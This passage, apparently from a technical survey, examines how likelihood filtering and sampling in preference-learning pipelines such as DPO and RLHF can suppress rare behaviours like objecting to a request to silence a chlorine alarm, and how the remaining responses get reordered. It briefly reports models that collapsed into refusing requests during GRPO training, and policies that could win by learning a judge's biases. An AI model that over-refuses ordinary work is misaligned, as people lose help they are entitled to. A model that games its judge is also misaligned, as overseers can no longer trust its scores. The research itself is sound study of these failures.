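Another reply is that one filtered dataset matters little if the developer keeps sampling from the updated model and collecting new labels. Kim and colleagues make the strongest mathematical case for this. Earlier analyses treated coverage as fixed, but in theirs coverage improves during training, because each update moves the model closer to the target and makes the next batch more informative.

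They measure coverage by the features of responses rather than their exact text. A sampling policy covers the target well if its responses vary enough in every feature that varies among the target's responses. An objection that has never been sampled can therefore count as covered if the sampled scripts differ in the features that distinguish an objection. This requires less than Song and colleagues' global coverage, but the analysis assumes that the features are known and that reward is a weighted sum of them.

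Let $C$ be the coverage number, $R$ the largest distance allowed between the starting and target parameters, and $\varepsilon$ the error allowed in the learned ones. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the numbers of labels needed are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

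With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give a million labels for a fixed dataset and about 46,000 for repeated rounds. But every batch must be larger than a threshold of roughly $C$, which in the worst case grows exponentially with $R$. Repeated rounds therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed once the sampler provides enough information, but getting that information at the start is still difficult.

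Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show how bad that start can be. They consider a choice between two responses, where the better one is so improbable under the reference policy that sampling may never draw it. Online DPO collects one labelled pair per round from its current policy. For $\beta$ below about 0.087, they proved that some reference policies give it a fixed chance of staying at least one eighth of a point below the optimum for

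$$\frac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That is about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. The bound grows as $\beta$ falls because the optimal policy would then adopt even an extremely rare response, so failing to find it costs more. It describes a worst case with no similar responses to learn from, and real language models can often generalise.

The sampler determines whether more rounds widen the support. Without truncation or a filter, the support already includes nearly every response, so later rounds change only how often each one appears. With a top-p limit or a likelihood filter, an excluded behaviour can enter a later dataset if labels on similar responses raise its probability above the threshold. Its probability can also fall further below the threshold, as the objection's did when the better scripts gained probability.

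On-policy rounds are better at correcting overestimates than underestimates. If a score that is too high raises the frequency of the harmful act to 2.2 percent, about 220 of the next 10,000 candidates will contain it, and annotators can reject them unless a filter removes them first. If the score for an objection is too low, the next round will contain even fewer objections, so annotators will have fewer chances to correct the mistake.

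To address this, Xie and colleagues add a bonus to the DPO objective that encourages the policy to produce responses unlike the reference policy's. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is one later paper on such bonuses.

### Pessimism about uncovered responses

Pessimistic methods lower the estimated reward of a response when the data provide little evidence about it. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the penalty depends on how far a response's features lie from those the labelled comparisons provide evidence about. If reward is a weighted sum of known features, one version guarantees with high probability that the trained policy will do at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, however poor the data's coverage.

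This guarantee covers only average reward, so one harmful behaviour could still become more common if other responses improve enough. It also doesn't ensure that training will reach a much better policy that the data don't cover. A large penalty on the unfamiliar objection could push its probability below the original 1 percent.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to DPO. Earlier pessimistic methods required developers to know how the responses in the dataset were generated, which they often don't when the responses come from other companies' models. The paper's method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a model on each. It then scores a response by the lowest probability any of the models gives it, after an adjustment that makes the models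 comparable.

The number of labels PEPO needs depends on how well the data cover one comparison policy $\pi^*$, whereas the guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the worst case over all policies. For a single prompt, the measure is

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of responses in the dataset. Take the policy that objects to the alarm request 97 percent of the time as $\pi^*$, and treat each behaviour as one response. If 1 percent of the responses in the data are objections, $C^*$ is about 94. If a filter removes them all, the formula divides by zero and $C^*$ is infinite. PEPO's guarantee then covers only comparisons with policies that don't object.

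In experiments on UltraFeedback, PEPO beat the starting Llama model in 76.1 percent of comparisons, while two earlier pessimistic methods did so in 70.7 and 69.7 percent. These win rates measure general response quality, and the proof applies only when each response has its own separate parameters. In a real language model, the ensemble members all start from the same reference policy and train on parts of the same filtered dataset. They could therefore all overestimate the same harmful act missing from that dataset, and taking the lowest estimate would not reveal the error.

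## How removing one response can reorder the others

A filter can also change how a model ranks the responses that remain. This happens when annotators differ in ways the dataset doesn't record, so no single reward function fits all their labels. It can happen even with unlimited labels and even if every response still appears sometimes.

### What the learned score measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is. Its example is a hypothetical assistant for college applicants that learns from mostly well-off customers. Most of them prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grants less, which benefits the majority slightly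 but does much more harm to the students who need them.

They proved that preference learning settles such disagreements by the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election, it gives each candidate points according to their place on every voter's list. The equivalent for preference data is the normalised Borda count,

$$\text{NBC}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

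where $D$ is the distribution of the responses that the pipeline compares, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the chance that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. It is a response's average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues treated all alternatives as equally likely. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that DPO follows the same ranking for any $D$, given unlimited data.

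Fitting a Bradley-Terry model adjusts the scores until each response's predicted average win rate against the sampled alternatives equals its actual average win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

If all annotators share one reward function, the Borda count ranks responses by that reward for any $D$. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, when all alternatives are equally likely, differences between annotators don't distort the ranking if they act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. An objection to silencing the chlorine alarm could easily violate this condition, because annotators might disagree about it far more than about two versions of the script.

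Hidden context can be substantial in real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on these pairs to estimate a range of scores for each response. In one version, the text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness pairs alone, 77 percent when it was trained on the harmlessness pairs alone, and 53 percent when it was trained on both.

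### How a third response decides between two others

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator and three responses. Type A gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The Bradley-Terry model turns each type's rewards into the probability that it prefers one response to another, and averaging over the types gives the probability for a random annotator.

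| Comparison | Type A | Type B | Random annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 beats response 2 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| Response 1 beats response 3 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
| Response 2 beats response 3 | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |

Response 2 narrowly beats response 1 when annotators compare them directly, but response 1 does better against response 3. The share of response 3 among the candidates, $d$, determines which advantage matters more. If responses 1 and 2 split the rest equally, the difference in their Borda counts is

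$$\text{NBC}(1) - \text{NBC}(2) = -0.0021\,(1 - d) + 0.0545\,d$$

This is zero at $d \approx 0.037$. At $d = 0.02$ the counts are 0.5005 for response 1 and 0.5014 for response 2, so DPO favours response 2. At $d = 0.04$ they are 0.5020 and 0.5018, so DPO favours response 1.

Now suppose response 3 stands for a behaviour that can be worded in many ways and makes up 4 percent of the candidates. If a perplexity cap removes about half of those wordings, the behaviour's share falls to 2 percent, and the response DPO ranks highest changes from response 1 to response 2. This happens even though no annotator has changed their mind about response 1 or 2 and response 3 is still in the dataset.

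The trained policy changes very little at these frequencies. If the reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy makes response 2 about 4 percent more probable than response 1 when $d = 0.02$. When $d = 0.04$, response 1 is the more probable one, by less than 1 percent.

The effect is larger in a variant of the example where Shirali and colleagues keep the first two responses and give response 3 a reward of 2 from both types. Neither type ranks response 3 first, but type A ranks it between the other two. The switch then happens at a share of only 0.9 percent. If all three responses are equally frequent, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ makes response 1 about 24 times as probable as response 2. If a filter removes response 3 altogether, response 2 becomes about 9 percent more probable than response 1.

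### Why more labels do not help

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the wrong probability for any pair of responses, some other sampling distribution over the same responses would produce different rewards.

The proof uses the fact that fitting gets only each response's average win rate right. Suppose the model overestimates how often an objection beats a bare script. Its errors on the objection's other comparisons must offset this for the objection's average to be right. If the bare script becomes more common, the errors no longer cancel, and the scores must change. Extra labels from the same distribution only make the original scores more precise.

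One alternative is a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses as input and estimates the chance that people prefer one to the other. With enough data and a flexible model, the estimate for one pair doesn't depend on how often other pairs appear. Munos and colleagues use this model to look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-response example, response 2 beats both others, so that policy always gives response 2, whether response 3 makes up 2 or 4 percent of the candidates.

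But removing a response completely can still change the equilibrium. In another of the paper's examples, response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each two-thirds of the time. Without a drift penalty, the equilibrium gives each response one-third of the time. If a filter removes response 3, the equilibrium gives response 1 every time.

Recording who gave each label can also prevent this reordering. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one annotator of each type labels every pair. Training uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Among those pairs, the log-odds of preferring one response equal the sum of the types' reward differences. Dividing by the number of types gives the difference in average reward, which doesn't depend on the other candidates.

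This method can waste a lot of data. In the three-response example, the two types would agree on fewer than 1 percent of comparisons between responses 1 and 2. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any direct training loss of this kind that reliably recovers the best policy must ignore the pairs on which types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this waste but takes more computation.

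A test of the agreement method on Llama 3 8B used three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The learned reward matched the true average reward's ordering on 93.9 percent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 percent for ordinary reward learning. The figures for DPO were 71.7 and 67.4 percent.

### Pairs built from the best of several candidates

Many pipelines sample $N$ candidates, mark the best as chosen and take the rejected response from the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed what a reward model learns from such pairs when a single underlying reward decides every comparison. In that setting, a filter can change the distances between scores without changing the ranking.

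Their cleanest case draws the rejected response independently from the base distribution, the distribution that generates the candidates. They build on *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), where the reward is the logarithm of the same chosen-to-rejected ratio as in Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share that scores strictly lower. Then, up to a constant,

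$$r(y) = \log \frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

This reward ranks responses in the same order as the underlying reward. If each response is improbable, the scores of two responses differ by about $(N-1)\log\big(F(y)/F(y')\big)$. This difference therefore depends on how much of the base distribution lies between them in quality.

Suppose 10 percent of candidates score no higher than a harmful response, and 50 percent score no higher than an acceptable one. With $N = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the acceptable response over the harmful one by $5^3 = 125$. If a filter removes three-quarters of the candidates that score between the two, the shares become 14 and 29 percent, and the factor falls to $2^3 = 8$. The acceptable response still ranks higher, but the model learns a much weaker preference for it.

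In practice the rejected response usually comes from the same set of candidates as the chosen one. The formula is then an approximation, which becomes more accurate as $N$ grows.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea by changing how often candidates at different quality levels appeared, then training reward models on pairs built from four candidates. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved the reward models' accuracy most, while removing them or adding high-scoring ones reduced it. On GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, removing middling responses helped. Whether a likelihood filter does harm would therefore depend on the task and on the quality of the improbable responses it removes. These experiments did not vary likelihood or measure a trained policy's behaviour.

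### Whether the unfiltered ranking is the right one

The ranking without a filter can be worse than the ranking with one. In the three-response example, the average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so response 2 is best on average. DPO ranks response 1 highest without a filter, but it ranks response 2 highest when filtering makes response 3 less common.

No voting rule is free of such problems. Arrow's theorem (1951) concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. It shows that no such rule can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power, and rank any two options without regard to a third. The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

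*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) argues that this last condition is too strict, because a third option can show how strongly people feel. One of Maskin's examples fits the alarm prompt. Suppose 45 percent of annotators rank a script with a warning first, an objection second and a bare script last. The other 55 percent rank the bare script first, the script with the warning second and the objection last.

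With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, the script with the warning beats the bare script by 245 points to 210. If a filter removes the objection, the bare script wins by 55 percent to 45. Maskin infers that the 45 percent who prefer the script with the warning probably care more about the difference between the scripts, because they rank the objection between them. Filtering out the objection removes this evidence of how strongly they hold their preference.

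He assumes, however, that nothing known in advance distinguishes the options. A language model's candidates don't meet this assumption, because some are far more frequent than others for reasons unrelated to how strongly people feel. If annotators always choose the response they rank higher, the script with the warning wins only when the objection makes up more than 10 percent of the candidates. At 1 percent, the bare script wins with or without the filter.

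Average reward is a natural standard, but ordinary preference labels can't identify it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons are not enough when context is hidden. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) makes a similar point. Collecting one comparison in each of many contexts reveals the average chance of winning but not the difference in average utility.

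Some rules still have better guarantees than others. Halpern and colleagues describe worst-case results for rewards between 0 and 1, where $\eta$ measures how sharply annotators respond to differences in reward. For large $\eta$, the best policy's average reward can be at least about $\eta$ times that of the policy the Borda count selects. For the Nash approach, this ratio is at most about $\eta/2$, and no rule can guarantee a lower ratio when each annotator contributes one comparison.

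### How large the effect is likely to be

Removing a small share of the candidates can reverse only close contests. Suppose a filter judges each response separately and removes a share $f$ of them. It can reverse the order of two remaining responses only if their Borda counts, calculated over the candidates it keeps, differ by less than

$$\frac{f}{1 - f}$$

A filter that removes 1 percent of responses ($f = 0.01$) can overturn a lead of at most 1 percentage point, and one that removes 5 percent ($f = 0.05$) can overturn at most 5.3 points. Reaching these limits requires every annotator to agree that the removed responses beat one of the two responses being compared and lose to the other. A filter that removes 30 percent could in principle overturn a lead of 43 points.

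Removing one rare response will therefore seldom reorder the others. But a strict filter can remove much more, as Kutalev and Markoff's filter did with their repetition data.

Shirali and colleagues looked for ranking changes in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as responses and political leanings as annotator types, and estimated each group's rewards from its answers. They could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20 percent) by changing how often each option appeared, without removing any. The top choice changed in 136 questions (9 percent).

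In half the cases, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. A filter that removes 5 percent of the candidates moves 5 percent of the probability. Shirali and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that would alter each ranking, whereas a likelihood filter would make that change only by chance. For most questions, the Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, possibly because the political groups often answered alike.

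Language models may behave differently because they compare many more candidates, including many near-ties, and because their responses share parameters. The Borda result assumes that each response can have any score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when scores must be a weighted sum of fixed features, a reward model can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

A developer could measure the effect by training one reward model on the filtered pairs and another on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered pairs. If the two models' rankings of the retained responses differ more than those of two models trained on different random samples, the filter has changed the ranking.

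## Experiments on values missing from candidate responses

The experiments closest to a test of likelihood filtering changed which values appear in the training data without using a likelihood filter. In some, researchers asked a model for more varied answers or rewrote the response pairs so that their stances differed. In another, they removed unsafe examples. The results show how much a missing value can matter.

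### What people choose and what models write

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices with models' answers on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reliance on reason. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and diversity.

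The survey covered 15,000 adults, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and chose the best of four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite ends of a value scale, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. About 70 percent of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel scales. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each scale was their average score.

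The researchers then sampled answers to the same prompts from 21 models and had GPT-4o place each answer relative to the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. People's scores centred on the balanced position and spread widely within every country. Only 41 percent of people's scores were at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

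The other 59 percent of people would not necessarily dislike the models' answers, because the calculation leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer. People picked that answer between 35 percent of the time (in India) and 61 percent (in the United States), compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice among four responses. The researchers excluded these choices because the Llama answer usually leaned the same way as the other models' answers, which gave people two options on that side.

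The exclusion also leaves only five or six choices per person across the two scales, because an American saw about 14 prompts on them and, at the average rate, chose the Llama answer on eight or nine. With so few choices, chance alone would spread people's scores widely, so the 41 percent is a rough figure.

The models' leaning also depended on the language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

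### Asking for four different answers

When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses independently from a model, the set contained at least one traditional response 15 percent of the time and at least one survival response 30 percent of the time, averaged across models. If the rates were the same on every prompt, about 4 percent of individual responses would be traditional and about 8.5 percent would express survival values.

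Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely to join it. They implemented it by asking the model, in a single instruction, to write four responses representing "diverse values". The instruction didn't name any of the four values on the scales, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival response to 53 percent. At a rate of 4 percent per answer, independent sampling would need about 23 answers to have a 60 percent chance of including a traditional response.

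The models could therefore write these responses but seldom did so by default. Asking for diversity raises what survey researchers call their inclusion probability, the chance that they enter the sample. A likelihood filter could undo some of this gain if it scored the responses under the ordinary prompt, without that request.

### What training learned from each set of candidates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the candidate responses limit what training can teach. They built three datasets from 5,463 training prompts in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. For the first, Llama 3.3 70B generated four answers to each prompt independently. The second used PRISM's original answers, which came from a different set of 21 models than the 21 in the survey. For the third, Llama 3.3 70B generated four diverse answers to each prompt at once.

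GPT-4o then chose the candidate that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values, and the researchers paired it with each of the other three. They trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original models' on 608 other prompts. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model won after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A win rate of 50 percent means training made no difference.

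| Target value | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The pattern was similar for supervised fine-tuning alone and for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses and rewards those that score above the group's average. With diverse candidates, most win rates for these methods were between 70 and 90 percent, but win rates for secular-rational values were 55 to 70 percent.

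Diverse candidates also made it easier to teach secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. When all four candidates were equally secular, the judge could only call a tie and the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily, so the label taught almost nothing about the value. A preference dataset therefore needs rejected responses that contrast with a common value, as well as chosen responses that express a rare one.

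Using 21 models instead of one helped cover traditional and survival values, but asking one model for diverse answers helped much more. A pool of other models, like the one used for OLMo 3's preference data, adds a missing behaviour only if some of those models show it by default. For example, if they have all learned to comply with requests to silence a chlorine alarm, sampling from more of them may add few responses that object.

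### One judge for labels and results

GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and scored the finished models. This is useful for comparing sources of candidates, because GPT-4o's judgments define what the models should learn. Even if it sometimes misjudges traditional values, it makes the same errors in training and testing, so a low score means the model failed to learn from the labels.

But the same design makes high win rates weaker evidence that people with traditional values would prefer the resulting models. On 120 comparisons labelled by the researchers, the judge was 85.8 percent accurate on the traditional scale and 78.3 percent accurate on the survival scale. A trained model could learn the judge's mistakes, such as a bias toward certain phrases, and win because of them. GRPO also used this judge for its reward, so it trained models directly on the standard used to test them.

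The researchers also adjusted the drift penalty in GRPO for each dataset, because some models collapsed into refusing requests. Training on independent candidates often used a stronger penalty, which would have limited how much those models changed. Diverse candidates still did better where the penalties were equal. For traditional values, the smaller model's win rate was 83 percent after training on diverse candidates and 51 percent after training on independent candidates from one model. The larger model's win rates were 79 and 62 percent.

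Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In each conversation, the first set of candidates has three diverse responses and one ordinary one, and later sets have four diverse responses. The training experiments did not use this dataset.

Community Alignment is also poorly suited to studying warnings or refusals because the instructions for generating its ready-made prompts excluded health, politics and online or offline safety, although annotators also wrote their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues consider their evidence for negatively correlated sampling weaker than their evidence against independent sampling because they tested negatively correlated sampling on only two value scales.

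### Pairs with little difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference pairs with opposing stances changed models' stances much more than standard pairs did. They measured stances with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 percent of them.

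Supervised fine-tuning had already set most of the stances. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of this change came in the first 9 percent of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Each shift matched the most common stance in the dataset, as 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach an opinion on immigration.

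The later effect of standard preference data was smaller but not negligible. With UltraFeedback, DPO changed the share of answers taking any given stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by at most 13 points. SimPO, a similar method without a reference policy, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. That change is larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration, although Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from preference training as minimal.

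The effect of the pairs with opposing stances also depended on the training method. When the labels favoured support for immigration, SimPO raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points, compared with 53 for DPO. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method widely used in classic RLHF, did not change the share, even though its reward model was trained on the same pairs.

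Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the drift penalty, and in their tests a smaller $\beta$ allowed larger changes. When the labels favoured opposition, the model may also have written too few opposing answers for PPO to reward. But a shortage of answers can't explain why PPO failed to increase support, which the model already expressed often. So including a value in the comparisons doesn't always teach it.

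For DPO, they report the reverse, that a smaller $\beta$ leads to a smaller change. The optimal-policy formula predicts a larger change, so these runs may have stopped well short of the optimum. Figures calculated from the formula, such as the 97 percent rate of objections at $\beta = 0.25$, assume that training runs to completion, and an actual run may stop much earlier.

### When one side's answers are scarce

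Filtering can make a value scarce without removing it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of scarcity by varying how often each of two groups' opinions appeared in the training data. The experiments used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which the groups' majority answers differed. For example, Democrats and Republicans disagreed on 200 questions.

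The researchers paraphrased some of the questions 25 times each and built 11 datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order.

All five sequences exaggerated the imbalance on the questions that training covered. When a group supplied less than half the answers in the data, the model agreed with it less often than its share of those answers. If the same happens with free-text responses, a value that a filter makes scarce could become even scarcer in the trained model. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still favoured the more common side. On questions that training did not cover, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

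The sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns from differences in reward among a model's own samples. When nearly all the samples choose the same option, GRPO has little difference to learn from.

They then tried to reverse preferences that models had already learned. The starting models ranged from almost always agreeing with Republicans to almost always agreeing with Democrats. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on nearly evenly split data brought all of them to equal agreement with both parties. DPO on balanced data left them near where they started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement. Some training sequences with GRPO failed at every mixture, probably because the models hardly ever sampled the opposing answer.

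A developer who finds that a behaviour was missing from earlier training may therefore need more than an equal number of examples of it in the next round of DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on it first would be more reliable, though in this study fine-tuning also exaggerated any imbalance in its data.

Preferences that later training had instilled by reversing earlier ones were also easier to undo. After three stages of training, the researchers took models that favoured Democratic answers and fine-tuned them on Republican ones. Models that had favoured Democratic answers since the first stage changed 28 percent of those answers, compared with 83 percent for models that had originally favoured Republican answers.

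A further experiment suggests that a model may learn a value even when it does not appear in the responses. Liu and colleagues took pairs of models with opposite political, educational or religious leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge or common sense. They fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. In every case, the smaller model agreed more with the group its teacher favoured than a model trained on the opposite teacher's answers did.

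Responses from other models can therefore carry values that nobody could detect by reading the responses. But the teacher models had strong preferences, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a model that rarely objects could pass on a tendency to object.

Scarcity is also easier to overcome in multiple-choice questions than in conversation, because the prompt lists every option and the model can choose a rare answer by writing one number. To object to silencing a chlorine alarm in conversation, the model has to think of the objection on its own.

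### Removing unsafe examples

In the closest safety experiment, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) trained simulated agents, including cars and drones, on 10,000 pairs of short recordings of behaviour. One label recorded which behaviour achieved more of the task's goal, and separate labels recorded whether each was safe. Their method, PreSa, learns from the preferences while also trying to make safe behaviour more likely and unsafe behaviour less likely.

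As a control, they removed every pair in which the preferred behaviour was unsafe, including pairs in which both behaviours were unsafe. This left only pairs with a safe winner, which might be expected to make the agents more cautious. The table gives the results on eight tasks. Cost measures unsafe behaviour, and a value below 1 is within the safety limit.

| | All pairs | Only pairs with a safe winner |
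|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Average cost | 0.81 | 1.77 |
| Tasks within the safety limit | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The results are more mixed than Gong and colleagues' conclusion that training on the filtered pairs fails to teach safe behaviour. Agents went from safe to clearly unsafe on three tasks, including one with a rolling ball, where the cost rose from 0.09 to 5.46. On the other five tasks, agents were within the cost limit but achieved less. On one of these five, the agent became safe only after filtering, but its cost and reward were both zero, so it may have stopped doing anything useful.

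The filter also left fewer pairs. Under the strictest safety limit, only 4,045 of the 20,000 recordings for the rolling-ball task were safe, so the filter must have removed at least 59 percent of its pairs. But sample size alone probably doesn't explain the failures, because in another test PreSa stayed within the limit on all three of these tasks with only 500 unfiltered pairs. With 100 pairs it exceeded the limit on two of them, so sample size could still matter if the filter left very few pairs.

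Removing unsafe examples had the opposite effect on agents that learned by imitation. On the same eight tasks, agents that copied all the recorded behaviour had an average cost of 3.36, compared with 0.82 for those that copied only complete runs within the safety limit. Removing bad examples helps imitators because they copy every example, whereas preference learning also uses bad examples as contrasts. Gong and colleagues infer that information about which behaviour achieves more is useful even when the behaviour is unsafe.

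The filter in this experiment kept a comparison between a safe and an unsafe behaviour only if the safe one won, so it depended on the preference label. A likelihood filter uses only probabilities and would remove different pairs. Unsafe behaviour was also common in much of this data, and the agents were controlling movement rather than writing text. The experiment suggests that removing bad examples from preference data can do harm, but it can't show what happens when a filter removes rare examples.

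### The missing comparison

None of these four papers trains models with and without a likelihood filter and measures a rare safety behaviour in each. Kutalev and Markoff compared filtered with unfiltered data, but they measured overall preference, and other differences between their datasets could explain the result.

A direct test would start with a set of labelled pairs that includes enough examples of the behaviour being tested, such as justified objections. Researchers would train one copy of a model on all the pairs, another on the pairs that pass the filter, and a third, as a control for size, on a random sample as large as the filtered set. People or a judge model that had no part in labelling the training pairs would then count how often each copy objects to requests that warrant an objection and to similar requests that don't.

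Such a test would need about 2,300 independent answers from each copy to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an objection rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce models that object at different rates.

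## Reweighting the responses that were kept

A developer can try to correct a filtered dataset without collecting new responses by changing how much each existing response counts. For example, if a filter removed half of the warnings, each remaining warning could count twice. This can restore the balance among behaviours that passed the filter, but it cannot recover a behaviour if the filter removed every example of it.

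### Inverse-probability weights

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the standard estimator for samples in which some units had a better chance of selection than others. Suppose response $i$ has a value $y_i$, such as its reward, and a known inclusion probability $q_i$. The estimate of the population total from a sample $s$ is

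$$\hat{Y}_{\text{HT}} = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

*Chapter 4 Unequal probability sampling*, from an online textbook, calls $1/q_i$ the design weight. This is the number of responses each sampled response represents. A response with a one-in-four chance of selection represents itself and three others.

To see why this works, let $\delta_i$ be 1 if response $i$ enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $\delta_i$ is $q_i$, so the inclusion probabilities cancel:

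$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Y}_{\text{HT}}\big] = \sum_{i:\, q_i > 0} \mathbb{E}[\delta_i]\, \frac{y_i}{q_i} = \sum_{i:\, q_i > 0} y_i$$

The estimate is right on average if every response has an inclusion probability $q_i$ above zero. Responses with $q_i = 0$ never enter the sum, so the estimate leaves out their total however large the sample is.

Dividing the estimated total by the population size gives an average. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights $w_i = 1/q_i$ instead:

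$$\bar{y}_{\text{H}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in s} w_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i \in s} w_i}$$

This form is slightly biased in small samples, but it suits rewards better because they have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every reward raises the Hájek average by exactly 1, whereas the change in the Horvitz-Thompson average depends on which responses entered the sample.

Suppose a model generates 10,000 responses to requests to silence a chlorine alarm. Behaviour A is a plain script, B is a script with a warning, and C is an objection. A filter keeps 96 percent of A, 50 percent of B and none of C. (These numbers are fictional.)

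| Behaviour | Generated | Kept | Weight | Share before the filter | Share after the filter | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain script | 9,000 | 8,640 | 1.04 | 90% | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| B: script with a warning | 900 | 450 | 2 | 9% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| C: objection | 100 | 0 | none | 1% | 0% | 0% |

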